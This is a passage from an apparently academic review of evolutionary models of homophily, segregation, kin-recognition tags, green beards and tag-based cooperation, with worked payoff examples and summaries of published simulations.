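In their third model, each individual inherits a probability p of accepting partners with its own tag and a probability q of accepting partners with other tags. Both start at 0 for everyone, and each mutation changes one of them by a small amount. The published results show one simulation with a/b = 0.5 and one with a/b = 2. In both, the population ended up interacting indiscriminately, but by quite different paths.

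To see why, suppose that everyone has the same p and q and that there are two tags with shares x₁ and x₂. The first tag's average payoff minus the second's is

(x₁ − x₂)(p²a − q²b).

The more common tag gains if q/p is less than √(a/b), and the rarer one gains if q/p is greater.

In the simulation with a/b = 0.5, the critical ratio is about 0.71. Early on, a mutant with a higher p and a low q arose among carriers of a fairly common tag. The tag spread because its carriers accepted each other, and a higher p became more valuable as it spread. The population reached p = 1 with q near 0 and one dominant tag.

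This homophilic phase lasted for thousands of generations, even though everyone was earning 0.5 per encounter. Indiscriminate individuals with ten equally common tags would have averaged 0.95. A newcomer with another tag could not bring that about, because hardly anyone accepted it. But in a population with one tag, q has almost no effect on payoffs, so it drifted. Once it passed 0.71, newcomers earned more than the residents, the other tags returned and q rose to 1. (The paper's main text puts this turning point at generation 7380 and the figure's caption at 6550.)

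In the simulation with a/b = 2, q rose to 1 first, and the population was heterophilic with many tags. After about 900 generations, a high p arose among carriers of a tag that happened to be common. With q at 1, common tags gain once p exceeds 0.71, so this tag took over and p rose to 1. From then on q made no difference and drifted again, but this time its drift could not bring back the other tags, because when p is 1 and a is twice b, no value of q can favour the rarer tag.

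The long homophilic phase therefore occurred only when encounters with other tags gave higher payoffs. That phase is the closest the third model comes to supporting Fu and colleagues' claim that homophily can evolve when a is less than b, but it was temporary.

### Which assumptions cause the disagreement

One cause is the strength of selection. When selection is weak, preferences hardly influence which tags are common, so the tags drift and many individuals share one. When selection is strong, heterophily keeps the tags diverse, so mixed meetings are frequent, and this favours heterophily further. The two studies used similar numbers of mutants per generation, with μ and ν ranging from 0.5 to 3 in Fu and colleagues' simulations and both equal to 1 in Ramazi and colleagues' simulations.

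Starting with ten equally common tags strengthens this effect because it gives heterophilic individuals as many opportunities as possible. If the simulations had started with a single tag, heterophilic individuals would have earned nothing and homophily would have won at any positive a. Ramazi and colleagues acknowledge that the initial conditions matter as much as the payoffs. Their threshold of 7 is therefore no more general than Fu and colleagues' K. Both depend on how often individuals meet their own tag. When tags mutate often enough to stay equally common, K approaches 9, the value Ramazi and colleagues calculated for an even start.

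Mutation also keeps the effects in Fu and colleagues' simulations small. Between 1% and 6% of offspring receive a completely random preference, and weak selection cannot move the average preference far from 0.5. Ramazi and colleagues point out that the average is often only 0.51 or 0.52. The result shows which way selection pushes preferences, but it does not show that a strongly homophilic population will emerge. Fu and colleagues report that stronger selection pushes preferences towards the extremes.

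The most important difference is the rule that forces individuals to choose between partners with their own tag and partners with other tags. Individuals in the model meet partners at random whatever they choose, so being closed to other tags wastes some of their meetings without helping them find their own tag. The rule would make sense if searching for one kind of partner ruled out searching for the other.

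Fu and colleagues address this problem in a supplementary analysis that gives each individual a separate p and q. The average p is greater than the average q under the same condition as before, a > Kb, and more individuals then have p > q than p < q. This strengthens their case, because it shows that the threshold does not depend on the forced choice.

But it changes the meaning of the threshold. With separate tendencies, weak selection raises the averages of p and q above 0.5, p in proportion to a and q in proportion to Kb. If a and b are equal and K is 0.56, q averages about 0.511 when p averages 0.520. Individuals then accept their own tag slightly more readily than other tags, but they accept other tags more readily than they would without selection.

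According to Ramazi and colleagues, the same supplement shows that indiscriminate interaction dominates both homophily and heterophily when a and b are positive. Fu and colleagues did not regard this as a counter-argument. Their claim holds if homophily means accepting one's own type more readily than the other. If it means refusing the other type, as segregation requires, their analysis is consistent with the sign condition.

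Later work still treats homophily as something that evolves easily. Chen, Chen and Fu (2025), in *Evolution of Sociality*, again give individuals separate preferences for their own and other types, and derive the conditions under which the population becomes more homophilic. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* cites both this paper and the 2012 one on the origins of homophily, and its main analysis assumes that individuals interact only with their own type. Its results on cooperation also show that a finding for weak selection can fail when selection is stronger. Under weak selection, adding a second kind of interaction does not affect whether cooperation evolves in the first, but in simulations with intermediate selection, adding an identical prisoner's dilemma reduced cooperation.

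### Tags that are not inherited

Both studies assume that offspring usually inherit their parent's tag. If newborns received random tags instead, no tag could take over. Ramazi and colleagues report that indiscriminate interaction then beats both other strategies in their second and third models, and that the temporary homophilic phase no longer occurs. In the first model, which has no indiscriminate strategy, homophily can still win, but with ten tags and equal payoffs it must start with more than 90% of the population.

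They conclude that something beyond these simple models must explain why homophily is common in nature. They suggest that homophily may help partners coordinate when a game has several possible solutions, and that spatial structure may also matter because neighbours tend to be related.

However, spatial structure does not always favour homophily. Flaig and Houy (2020), in *Random tags can sustain high heterophily levels*, simulated a prisoner's dilemma on a grid in which nobody could refuse to play. Homophilic individuals cooperated with those who shared their tag and defected against those who did not, and heterophilic individuals did the reverse. With two tags and a benefit 4.2 times the cost, heterophilic individuals made up about 10% of the population when offspring inherited their parent's tag, but close to 40% when tags were random.

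Homophilic and heterophilic individuals had the same average payoff at the start of the simulations with random tags. But individuals compete with their neighbours to reproduce, so a high payoff helps an individual less when its neighbours' payoffs are also high. In a version with only these two strategies, Flaig and Houy found that the link between an individual's payoff and its neighbours' payoffs differed between the strategies. In the first generation, heterophilic individuals had 1.12 offspring on average and homophilic ones 0.88. In the full model, heterophily reached high levels only for a narrow range of benefits, mutation rates and strengths of selection, and it never did so when each individual had four neighbours instead of eight.

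## Can two segregated types persist side by side?

Types that refuse to interact with each other no longer affect each other's payoffs, but they still compete for places in the next generation. In the simulations of homophily in the last section, nine of the ten tags disappeared even though carriers of different tags did not interact. A second type therefore needs something besides segregation to keep it in the population.

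### Competition without contact

Under perfect segregation, every type-1 individual earns its own-type payoff, U11, and every type-2 individual earns U22. If type 1's share is x, the population average is xU11 + (1 − x)U22. Type 1 exceeds this average by (1 − x)(U11 − U22), so the replicator dynamics become

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(U11 − U22).

The cross-type payoff has dropped out. The sign of the change does not depend on x, so the type with the higher own-type payoff gains share at every mix until the other is gone. Both types persist only if U11 and U22 are equal.

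A small payoff gap is enough for one segregated type to take over. Suppose U11 is 1.05 and U22 is 1, and individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoffs. The ratio of type 1 to type 2 then grows by 5% per generation. Starting from an even split, type 1 makes up 62% of the population after 10 generations, 92% after 50 and 99% after 100.

Even if the payoffs are exactly equal, chance eventually eliminates one type. In a population of 1,000 that starts evenly split, with each generation a random draw from the last, this takes about 1,400 generations on average.

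Better sorting can end coexistence. In the donation game, defectors persist when everyone chooses between two candidates, but perfect sorting would eliminate them because they would meet only each other and earn nothing.

### When the rarer type finds fewer partners

Two types can earn equal payoffs among themselves and still fail to coexist, because members of the rarer type have more trouble finding each other. Suppose each individual carries one of two tags, and earns 1 if it meets someone with its own tag within three tries and nothing otherwise. If the tags start at 60% and 40%, carriers of the more common tag succeed 94% of the time and carriers of the rarer tag 78% of the time. The more common tag's share rises to 64% in the next generation and 99% by the sixth.

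More tries slow this down but don't reverse it, so the even split is unstable, as it is with the snails. With ten tries, a tag carried by 40% of the population has a disadvantage of only 0.6%. But if chance reduces its share to 10%, its carriers fail to find a partner 35% of the time.

### Crozier's paradox

Biologists call a version of this problem Crozier's paradox, after Ross Crozier. Some animals, plants and microorganisms use inherited tags to recognise relatives, and help those whose tags match their own. Carriers of a common tag meet more individuals with the same tag, so they receive more help and their tag spreads. Once everyone carries the same tag, individuals can no longer use it to tell relatives from strangers. Recognition by inherited tags should therefore eliminate the tag diversity it needs, yet some species still rely on it. House mice, for example, recognise relatives by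 an inherited odour.

Crozier suggested that tags persist because they have a second function. The usual candidate is resistance to parasites. Parasites adapt to common hosts, which gives carriers of rare genes an advantage. Scott, Grafen and West (2023), in *Host–parasite coevolution and the stability of genetic kin recognition*, modelled this adaptation explicitly and found that it maintains tag diversity only under narrow conditions. If parasites adapt slowly, they attack tags that were common some generations ago, and a tag that is common now can take over. If infection does too little harm, it cannot offset the common tag's advantage. If it does great harm, tag frequencies swing so widely that diversity can disappear, unless parasites adapt almost at once. Even when parasites do maintain tag diversity, recognition tends to make hosts more vulnerable, because helping carriers of the same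 tag reduces diversity in the resistance genes.

The model avoids these problems if individuals can evolve to use a recognition gene that has no role in resistance. Parasites can then keep that gene diverse indirectly, through its statistical association with the resistance genes. Evidence from mice also counts against the original idea. Earlier studies pointed to immune genes as the tags, but when Green and colleagues separated candidate tags from overall relatedness, they traced recognition to a urinary protein.

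Mate choice is another possible second function of tags. *Crozier's paradox revisited* (Holman, van Zweden and colleagues, 2013) shows that tags can stay diverse if individuals help those with the same tag but prefer mates with a different one. A carrier of a rare tag then gets less help but has more potential mates.

### Searching for a match

Scott, Grafen and West (2022), in *Multiple social encounters can eliminate Crozier's paradox and stabilise genetic kin recognition*, questioned the assumption behind the paradox that an individual loses its chance to interact when it meets a partner whose tag does not match. In their model, the individual instead moves on to another partner with probability s, and otherwise gives up.

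The 2023 model includes the same kind of search, and its formula shows how much searching helps. Suppose each encounter has a 25% chance of being with a genetically identical relative and is otherwise with a random stranger. With two tags, at 10% and 90%, the chances of finding a match are:

| Chance of searching again after a mismatch (s) | Carrier of the rare tag | Carrier of the common tag |
|---|---|---|
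| 0 | 32.5% | 92.5% |
| 0.9 | 83% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Searching removes the common tag's advantage, but the rare tag gains one only because a match on it is better evidence of kinship, as Alan Grafen had proposed earlier. The University of Oxford's *Solving 'Crozier's paradox' shows genetic kin recognition can evolve easily* compares tags to surnames, because two people called Fernsby are probably related, whereas two people with a common surname probably are not.

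In the example, a partner with the matching rare tag is a relative 77% of the time, and one with the matching common tag only 27%. If help adds three times as much to the recipient's fitness as it takes from the helper's, then by Hamilton's rule selection favours helping when relatedness is above one third. Selection therefore favours helping among carriers of the rare tag but not among carriers of the common one, where individuals who accept help but give none spread. Carriers of the common tag then receive less help, and the rare tag becomes more common. Once neither tag is above two-thirds of the population, selection favours helping among carriers of both.

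Without repeated encounters, this effect is usually too weak to keep tags diverse. Rousset and Roze found that the common tag's advantage in being recognised outweighs it except in restrictive conditions. Scott and colleagues found that when searching is free and unlimited, tags stay diverse wherever kin selection favours helping only relatives.

Real searches are limited and have a cost, and the range of conditions that preserve diversity shrinks as s falls or the search cost rises. In one case, the cost of helping was 0.1, and a carrier of a very rare tag with few relatives nearby had an average search cost of 0.9. Diversity still survived in more than half of the conditions under which it survived without a search cost. Limits on the number of encounters reduce diversity more, because a carrier that fails to find a match also receives less help. Bacteria can't move around and choose partners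 as birds and mammals can, so they may be less able to preserve rare tags in this way.

In *Crozier's paradox and kin recognition*, Scott compares the proposed solutions in simpler models and concludes that, without restrictive assumptions, only repeated encounters lead to the reliable and highly cooperative kin recognition found in nature.

This solution depends on costly help and on the presence of relatives. If two individuals with the same tag both gain from interacting, non-helpers cannot undermine the common tag, and free searching only makes the two tags equal. Which tag survives then depends on the own-type payoffs, or on chance if those payoffs are the same.

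### A battle of messages

Tags can also disappear if players with different tags do interact but the interactions go badly. Ramazi, Riehl and Cao (2018), in *Homophily, heterophily and the diversity of messages among decision-making individuals*, study players who exchange a free message before each game. A homophilic cooperator cooperates only with players who sent the same message, and a heterophilic cooperator only with those who sent a different one. Everyone plays everyone, so the groups are separate only in how they treat each other.

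Suppose all players are homophilic cooperators. Two players with the same message cooperate and earn R each, and two with different messages defect and earn P each, where R is greater than P. This is the snail game with messages in place of coils, so players with the most common message earn the most. The study proves that whichever message is most common at the start takes over, however many messages there are and however small its lead. If several messages tie for most common, they end up with equal shares, but the smallest disturbance breaks the tie. A new message that arises by mutation quickly dies out.

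If all players are heterophilic cooperators, those who send the rarest message get the highest payoff, as heterophilic individuals with the rarest tag did in the last section. The messages converge to equal shares, and a new message spreads until it is as common as the others. Both results hold for any game in which mutual cooperation gives a higher payoff than mutual defection.

A prisoner's dilemma with both homophilic and heterophilic cooperators can cycle endlessly. When homophilic cooperators with one message fill the population, a heterophilic cooperator who sends that message can invade, because it defects against players who cooperate with it. Its descendants take over, but they cooperate with anyone who sends a different message, so a homophilic cooperator who does so can exploit them and take over in turn. Several messages persist in this model only by becoming common in turn, and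 in a small population chance could eliminate a message while it is rare.

### Two intolerant groups on a grid

Traulsen and Claussen (2004), in *Similarity based cooperation and spatial segregation*, compare the same groups of red and blue players with and without spatial structure. Intolerant players help only their own colour, and tolerant players help everyone. Helping lowers the giver's payoff by c and raises the receiver's by a larger amount. An intolerant player never earns less than a tolerant player of its own colour, because it doesn't lose c by helping the other colour. In a well-mixed population, tolerance therefore disappears and one colour dies out. Which colour survives depends on the starting mix.

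Both colours survive on a grid. Each player interacts with its eight nearest neighbours and then copies the strategy, including the colour, of whichever neighbour earned the most. A random arrangement on an 80-by-80 grid stopped changing within ten generations. Most players were intolerant and lived in patches of a single colour.

Traulsen and Claussen measured the separation with an index that compares the share of all reds living in each small area with the share of all blues living there. The index is 0 if the two shares match everywhere and 1 if no area contains both colours. It was 0.715, compared with 0.273 for a random arrangement, and hardly depended on the cost of helping.

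The patches last because a player compares itself only with its neighbours. On a straight border between intolerant reds and intolerant blues, a red player has five red neighbours and earns five times its own-type payoff. The blue players opposite earn the same if helping lowers both colours' payoffs by the same amount. The reds just behind the border have eight red neighbours and earn eight times the own-type payoff, so the border player copies one of them and stays red. Blue border players stay blue for the same reason.

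Space also relaxes the requirement that own-type payoffs be equal. If blues earn more among themselves than reds do, the straight border still holds as long as the red payoff is more than five-eighths of the blue payoff. In a well-mixed population, the slightest difference would eliminate the reds. The corners of a patch are weaker, because a red player at a right-angled corner touches a blue player with seven blue neighbours and turns blue once the red payoff falls below seven-eighths of the blue payoff.

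Random changes make the patches coarser. When Traulsen and Claussen let each player's colour and tolerance change with a probability of 2%, most small patches vanished within 100 generations and larger ones remained.

In another version, a player surrounded by its own colour becomes tolerant, because it no longer needs to tell colours apart. Intolerant players of the other colour can then invade, and waves of red and blue follow one another across the grid. Both colours persist if their costs of helping are similar. If one colour's cost is more than 8/3 times the other's, the colour with the lower cost, which also has the higher own-type payoff, dominates.

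Separation can outlast the behaviour that caused it. Traulsen and Claussen added a rule that players become tolerant if they expect all their neighbours to help them, and intolerant if they expect at least two to exploit them. When the cost was below 40% of the benefit, everyone ended up helping everyone, but the colours stayed in separate patches and the index was still 0.719. This outcome was stable only when all players updated at the same time, not when they updated one at a time.

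Patches can persist even when players move. Ichinose, Saito and colleagues (2015) simulated players who can migrate in *Transitions Between Homophilic and Heterophilic Modes of Cooperation*. Under a wide range of conditions, the players segregated and cooperated within their own groups. Under other conditions, they cooperated with the other group, and the two groups were well mixed in space. The two outcomes alternated as the temptation to defect increased.

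### Fixed membership and separate limits

Selection between types also stops if nobody can change type and people learn only from their own group. *Evolution via imitation among like-minded individuals* (Masuda, 2013) models two groups, X and Y, whose shares of the population are constant. People meet at random but copy only successful members of their own group.

Suppose two people who meet each choose option A or B, and earn nothing if their choices differ. Members of group X earn 1.3 from coordinating on A and 0.7 from coordinating on B, while members of group Y earn 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose also that all of X chooses A and all of Y chooses B. If X makes up a share p of the population, a member of X earns 1.3p on average and would earn 0.7(1 − p) by switching, so X stays with A if p is above 35%. By the same reasoning, Y stays with B if p is below 60%. Between these limits, each group can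 keep its own option indefinitely, although the whole population can also settle on A or on B from other starting points.

With equal groups, members of X have an average payoff of 0.65 and members of Y 0.6. This gap would eventually eliminate Y if people copied successful members of either group and took on their preferences. Masuda argues that learning only from one's own group can itself resist invasion here, because a member of X who also copied from Y would sometimes pick up B, which gives X's members a lower payoff.

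Even when labels are fixed, one group can have more surviving children than the other, and if both draw on the same limited resources, the faster-growing group takes over. Both types can persist if each has its own habitat. If there is room for 600 individuals of type 1 and 400 of type 2, for example, each type grows until its habitat is full, and the population settles at 60% and 40% even if U11 is twice U22.

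Two segregated types can persist side by side even if the limits on their numbers are only partly separate. In the standard ecological model of competition, g is the room an individual takes up in the other type's habitat, relative to the room it takes up in its own. If the habitats have room for 600 of type 1 and 400 of type 2, both types survive when g is below two-thirds. At g = 0.5, they settle at about 533 and 133. At g = 0.7, type 2 dies out. Refusing to interact with the other type changes g only if it also leads the two types to use different land, food or customers.

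### Two conventions in separate networks

People can also change their strategy and their partners without copying whoever earns the most. Economists have studied this case using conventions, such as a choice of software, that are worth more when partners share them. A person's type here is the convention they currently follow.

*On the Formation of Interaction Networks in Social Coordination Games* (Watts and Jackson 2001), the working paper behind Jackson and Watts (2002), models a network in which both people must agree to form a link, either can cut it, and each gives up some payoff to maintain it. In each period, one randomly chosen pair reconsiders its link, and then one randomly chosen person reconsiders which convention to follow. People respond to the current situation without looking ahead.

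Suppose two linked people earn 4 each if both follow convention A, 2 each if both follow B, and nothing if they follow different conventions. Each person also loses 1 per link, so the net payoffs per link are 3, 1 and −1. Take ten people, six who follow A and four who follow B, with each person linked to everyone of their own type and no one of the other type. Each A follower earns 15 and each B follower earns 3.

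Despite this gap, nobody gains by changing. A link between the groups would lower both sides' payoffs by 1, and a follower of B who switched to A would mismatch all three partners and earn −3. Both conventions therefore survive in separate networks if each group has at least two members, links within either group are worth their cost, and a link between the groups is not worth its cost to at least one side. If mismatched links were worth their cost to both sides, everyone would link to everyone and the population would settle on a single convention.

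Occasional mistakes undermine the split in the long run. If one follower of B switches to A by mistake, its old partners can cut their links to it before it switches back, and the followers of A will then accept it. The groups now have seven and three members, and nothing restores the earlier split of six and four. Further mistakes can change the group sizes in either direction until one group is gone.

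A uniform population is harder to disturb, because a single person who switches by mistake has nobody to link with and soon switches back. Two people must make this mistake to start a new group, so as mistakes become very rare, the population spends almost all its time with a single convention. In the example, this can be either A or B, even though everyone would earn more with A. If each person can maintain only a limited number of links, the long-run network may consist of several separate groups, but they all follow the same convention.

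How long a split lasts depends on how often people make mistakes. If mistakes are rare, two conventions can coexist for a long time, although the model predicts that one will eventually disappear.

In Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2005), a person can create a link without the other side's consent and bears its cost. Two separate groups can also be an equilibrium in this model if a link costs more than a mismatched pair earns from it, but they do not last in the long run. When linking costs are low, the population settles on the risk-dominant convention, the better choice for someone who thinks a partner is equally likely to follow either, and when they are high it settles on the convention that gives everyone the highest payoff.

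The need for consent may not explain why the two models select different conventions. An earlier version of Goyal and Vega-Redondo's paper, *Network Formation and Social Coordination*, reports that its findings also hold if both people must propose a link. A more likely reason is that their players can change their links and convention in one step. In the ten-person example, a follower of B who switched to A and linked to all six of A's followers at once would earn 18 instead of 3. Watts and Jackson note that models in which people move to a new location, replacing all their ties and changing convention together, also tend to end with the most rewarding convention. Separate conventions are therefore likely to last longest where changing convention means losing old partners before gaining new ones.

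## What happens when outsiders can copy the label?

Segregation by tag protects cooperators only as long as the tag predicts behaviour. In this section, individuals see each other's tags but not their strategies, so a type combines a tag and a strategy. A helper helps only those who share its tag. A cheat carries the same tag and accepts help, but gives none.

### How a cheat invades

In a donation game with v = 1.5 and c = 0.5, if everyone has a red tag and helps only other reds, each individual earns v − c = 1. A blue newcomer that never helps earns nothing because reds don't help it, so the tag keeps out defectors that lack it.

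A red newcomer that never helps earns 1.5. If cheats make up a share y of the reds, a cheat earns v(1 − y) and a helper earns v(1 − y) − c, so a cheat always earns c more. If individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, the cheats' share grows by a factor of v/(v − c) per generation, which is 1.5 here. Starting from 1%, cheats make up 58% of the population after ten generations and all of it after twelve.

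Cheats can arise inside the group as well as outside it. A blue defector can acquire a red tag, and a red helper's offspring can keep the tag but stop helping. A tag that lowers its bearer's fitness deters only the blue defector. Red helpers and red cheats have the same loss from the tag, so the fitness difference between them is still c.

The rule αv > c from the donation game also applies here if α measures how reliably the tag indicates the strategy. Let h be the share of tag carriers who help, and f the share of defectors who carry the tag. When a helper meets a carrier, it receives help with probability h. A defector receives help only if it has the tag too, so its average chance is fh. The difference is

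α = h(1 − f).

Helpers earn more than the average defector if h(1 − f)v > c, which in this example means that α must exceed one third.

Suppose a population of 100 has 40 red helpers, 10 red cheats and 50 blue defectors. Then h is 0.8, f is one sixth and α is 0.67. Helpers have an average payoff of 0.35, and defectors, red and blue together, average 0.10, so helpers become more common. But red cheats average 0.60 and blue defectors average 0. The next generation has 70 red helpers, 30 red cheats and no blue defectors. Every defector now has the red tag, so α is zero even though 70% of carriers still help. The helpers disappear within three more generations.

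### Green beards

A tag is perfectly reliable if a single gene produces both the tag and the help. Gardner and West (2010), in *Greenbeards*, trace this idea to W. D. Hamilton's 1964 thought experiment about a gene, or a cluster of tightly linked genes, that gives its carriers a conspicuous trait, lets them recognise it in others, and makes them help those who have it. Richard Dawkins used a green beard as the example of such a trait in *The Selfish Gene* (1976).

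If a share x of the population carries the gene, carriers earn x(v − c) on average and everyone else earns 0. The gene therefore spreads from any starting share if v > c. Carriers need not be relatives, because they only have to share this one gene. Green beards therefore differ from what Dawkins called the armpit effect, in which animals recognize relatives by smell, because relatives tend to share genes throughout the genome.

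Gardner and West call individuals that carry the beard but do not help "falsebeards". The risk of falsebeards led many biologists to dismiss green beards as a curiosity, but Gardner and West list real examples of four kinds. In the table, d is the harm to a victim and k is the cost of inflicting it.

| What carriers do | Example | The gene spreads if |
|---|---|---|
| Help only other carriers | Slime mould cells with the *csa* gene stick together and form a joint fruiting body | v > c |
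| Help everyone, but only carriers can use the help | A bacterial plasmid makes plants produce food that only bacteria with the plasmid can digest | v > c/x |
| Harm only non-carriers | Fire ant workers kill queens that lack a particular gene variant | d > k(1 − x)/x |
| Harm everyone, but carriers are immune | Bacteria release a toxin that does not affect their own clones | d > k/x |

A gene for helping only other carriers can spread when it is rare, but a gene for attacking only non-carriers can't. If an attack harms the victim three times as much as the attacker, for example, the attacking gene spreads only once more than a quarter of the population has it.

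Traulsen and Nowak (2007) point out in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* that falsebeards, which carry the tag without helping, are impossible in the slime mould because the same adhesion between cells serves as both the tag and the help. Side-blotched lizards are closer to being vulnerable. Blue-throated males recognise each other and cooperate in guarding mates, but separate genes control the throat colour and the cooperation. According to Gardner and West, strong selection related to the mating system keeps these genes together. They expect green beards to be most common in microorganisms and unlikely to matter in humans or social insects.

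### Cooperation between similar agents

In *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001) asked whether arbitrary tags could support cooperation without a gene that ties tag and behaviour together. Each of their 100 simulated agents had a tag between 0 and 1 and a tolerance. An agent helped another if their tags differed by no more than its own tolerance. Helping reduced the helper's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1.

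In each generation, every agent had three chances to help a randomly chosen partner. Each agent then compared its score with another random agent's, and the higher scorer left an offspring. One offspring in ten received a random new tag, and one in ten a slightly different tolerance. Over 30,000 generations, agents took 73.6% of their chances to help.

The simulations began with random tags and an average tolerance of about 0.5, so agents helped about two-thirds of the time. Less tolerant agents received as much help as others but gave less, so they spread. By generation 70 of one typical run, average tolerance had fallen to 0.02 and the rate of helping to 43%. Then a small group with similar tags happened to do well, and soon 75–80% of the population had tags within each other's tolerance.

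Such a cluster does not last. While few outsiders have tags similar enough to exploit it, there is little selection against tolerance, and average tolerance drifts up from 0.010 to 0.027. Eventually a mutant appears whose tag is close enough to receive the cluster's help, but whose own tolerance is too low to return it. Its descendants multiply and displace the cluster, and helping declines. But they all inherit the same tag, so they help each other, and helping recovers as they become the new dominant cluster.

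How often agents helped depended on how many chances they had and on the cost of helping. With one or two chances per generation instead of three, they helped less than 5% of the time, and with ten they helped 79% of the time. With three chances, the rate stayed near 74% at costs up to 0.3, then fell to 60% at 0.4, 25% at 0.5 and 2% at 0.6.

Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, objected that the model rules out the most important kind of cheating. Tolerance cannot fall below zero, and the difference between identical tags is zero, so agents with identical tags always help each other. Up to 97% of the agents in a dominant cluster had identical tags. The mutant in the cycle can exploit the old cluster, but its descendants cannot exploit one another because they share its tag.

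Roberts and Sherratt repeated the simulations with one change, letting tolerance fall just below zero so that an agent could refuse to help anyone, including agents with its own tag. Agents with the same tag were then playing an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and the rate of helping dropped from 73.6% to 1.48%.

In a reply to Roberts and Sherratt, Riolo and colleagues reproduced this result but attributed it to how often mutation produced agents that never help. When they weakened the bias towards such mutants, similarity could again support cooperation, to an extent that depended on the number of encounters, the cost of helping and how agents reproduced. They accepted that cheats can invade any single tag group, but argued that new groups can form as old ones collapse, so cooperation can be common in the population even if no group is stable. They also suggested that tags such as a language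 or an accent are hard to copy, which would slow the cheats down.

### Moving from tag to tag

The dispute is therefore about whether helpers find new tags faster than cheats find them. Vincent Jansen and Minus van Baalen studied this question in *Altruism through beard chromodynamics* (2006), using a spatial model with one gene for the tag and another for the strategy. In the model, many tags coexist, and cooperation reaches high levels even when spatial structure alone could not sustain it.

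Traulsen and Nowak analysed a similar race in a finite population without spatial structure. Individuals play the donation game only with others who have the same tag. In each step, one random individual compares its payoff with another's and is more likely to copy the other if that payoff is higher. In one simulation with 50 individuals, red helpers prevailed until red cheats took over after about 1,200 steps. Defection lasted until blue helpers spread at about step 4,500, and blue cheats invaded at about step 6,000.

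The change from red defection to blue cooperation depends on chance. A single blue helper among red defectors earns 0, the same as they do, and gains an advantage only if a second blue helper appears for it to meet.

Two mutation rates therefore matter. Let m₁ be the rate at which an individual changes its strategy but keeps its tag, which produces cheats. Let m₂ be the rate at which it changes both at once, which produces helpers with a fresh tag. Traulsen and Nowak show that, if mutations are rare and selection is weak, helpers are more common than defectors over time if

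v/c > 1 + 2m₁/m₂.

The ratio depends on how tightly tag and strategy are linked:

| How individuals acquire tags and strategies | v/c must exceed |
|---|---|
| Separate genes, with ten binary digits for the tag, one for the strategy and one copying error per 1,000 digits | about 201 |
| One gene, in which half of the part that sets the strategy also affects the tag | 3 |
| One gene, in which all of the part that sets the strategy also affects the tag | 1 |
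| Switching to any other combination equally often, with 2 tags | 3 |
| Switching to any other combination equally often, with 10 tags | 1.2 |

With separate genes, a defector almost never becomes a helper and changes its tag in the same step, so cheats arise far more often than new groups of helpers. Traulsen and Nowak conclude that tags on separate genes need spatial structure to support cooperation, as in Jansen and van Baalen's model. The last two rows suit people who learn by imitation. Someone who finds that the red tag no longer brings help might try cooperating under a blue one. With K tags, the condition becomes v/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1), so when there are many tags, v/c needs to be only slightly above 1.

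These conditions describe averages over time, so helpers can be more common than defectors overall even if every group of helpers eventually collapses. More frequent mutation also raises the threshold. A very large population may always contain a few defectors with every tag, in which case a new tag would not protect helpers from defectors.

Tags need not match exactly for cooperators to help. *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* (Kroumi, 2026) models traits as positions on a grid with any number of dimensions. Cooperators are less likely to help partners whose traits are further from their own, and a mutation moves an offspring one step from its parent. Kroumi shows that the benefit-to-cost ratio needed for cooperation falls as recognition becomes sharper, and is lowest when cooperators help only exact matches. The ratio also falls as the number of dimensions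 rises.

In Kroumi's model, frequent tag mutation helps cooperation, while frequent strategy mutation makes it harder to maintain. The required ratio approaches its minimum when tags change often enough, and cooperation becomes much harder when they rarely change. Tags and strategies mutate independently, as they would on separate genes, and the population has no spatial structure. Cooperation can still win, probably because a steady supply of new tags keeps the population spread over many of them. Traulsen and Nowak's formula assumes that mutations are too rare for this.

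### Ethnocentrism between neighbours

Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006) presents the best-known model of tags on a grid. Immigrants with random traits settle on a 50-by-50 grid. Each agent has one of four colours, a rule for whether to help neighbours of its own colour, and a rule for whether to help neighbours of other colours. Helping a neighbour lowers an agent's chance of reproducing in that round by one percentage point and raises the neighbour's by three. Offspring settle next to their parents and usually inherit all their traits. Agents that help only their own colour come to dominate the grid.

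The grid sustains cooperation without any colours, so this result is a weak explanation of why people favour strangers who share an arbitrary label. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* reports that more cooperation evolves when groups are removed from the model. In replications without colours, about 80% of agents on the grid cooperate. With four colours but random partners, about 86% help nobody.

The grid matters because neighbours are mostly clones. Tracing the agents' ancestry shows that about 75% of neighbouring pairs descend from the same immigrant, as do 89% of neighbouring pairs of the same colour. Colour is therefore a fairly accurate cue of kinship. Agents that help only their own colour do better than agents that help everyone because they refuse to help the few neighbours who are not relatives.

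If this is the explanation, a better cue of kinship should replace colour. When some agents can recognise common descent directly, those that help only relatives do reach about 76% of the population, and those that help only their own colour fall to about 16%. Helping only one's own colour should also do less well when colour is a worse cue of kinship. If 30% of offspring change colour, agents that help everyone overtake those that help only their own colour.

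A cheat with the right colour does badly in this model because its offspring settle around it and refuse to help it, just as it refuses to help them. The model therefore shows how relatives can use a label to exclude others, but it does not explain trust between unrelated carriers of the same label.

### Tags that undermine cooperation

Tags can reduce cooperation when family or neighbourhood already makes it advantageous. García, van Veelen and Traulsen (2014) combined tags with population structure in *Evil green beards*. When assortment was low, the population alternated between tag-based cooperation and defection, as in the models above. When assortment was high, individuals used tags to withhold help from those without the tag, who would otherwise have received it.

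The constant-assortment model shows how this can happen. Suppose everyone is red and helps everyone, with v = 1.5, c = 0.5 and α = 0.4. Each individual earns 1. As before, a rare defector earns only 0.9, so defection cannot spread. Now a blue newcomer arrives that helps only blues. In 40% of its encounters it meets another blue, they help each other, and it earns 1. In the other 60% it meets a red, accepts help without giving any, and earns 1.5. It earns 1.3 on average, so blues spread.

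The blues keep their advantage at every mix, as long as the reds go on helping everyone. Once the population is entirely blue, everyone helps everyone again. But a blue's rule for treating other colours doesn't affect its payoff when no other colour is present, so the rule of helping every colour can return by chance. A newcomer with a third tag can then repeat the process.

In this case, a defector gains nothing by copying the blue tag. A rare blue cheat among blue helpers again earns 0.9, while the helpers earn 1. Strong assortment therefore protects a group against cheats that carry its tag, but not against a new group that accepts its help and gives none back.

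### Groups that survive copying

A copied label is dangerous only if the copier gains by behaving differently from the group. To test a group, compare what members earn with each other and what a lone copier earns if it carries their label but uses another strategy. Without assortment inside the group, four games from earlier sections give these results:

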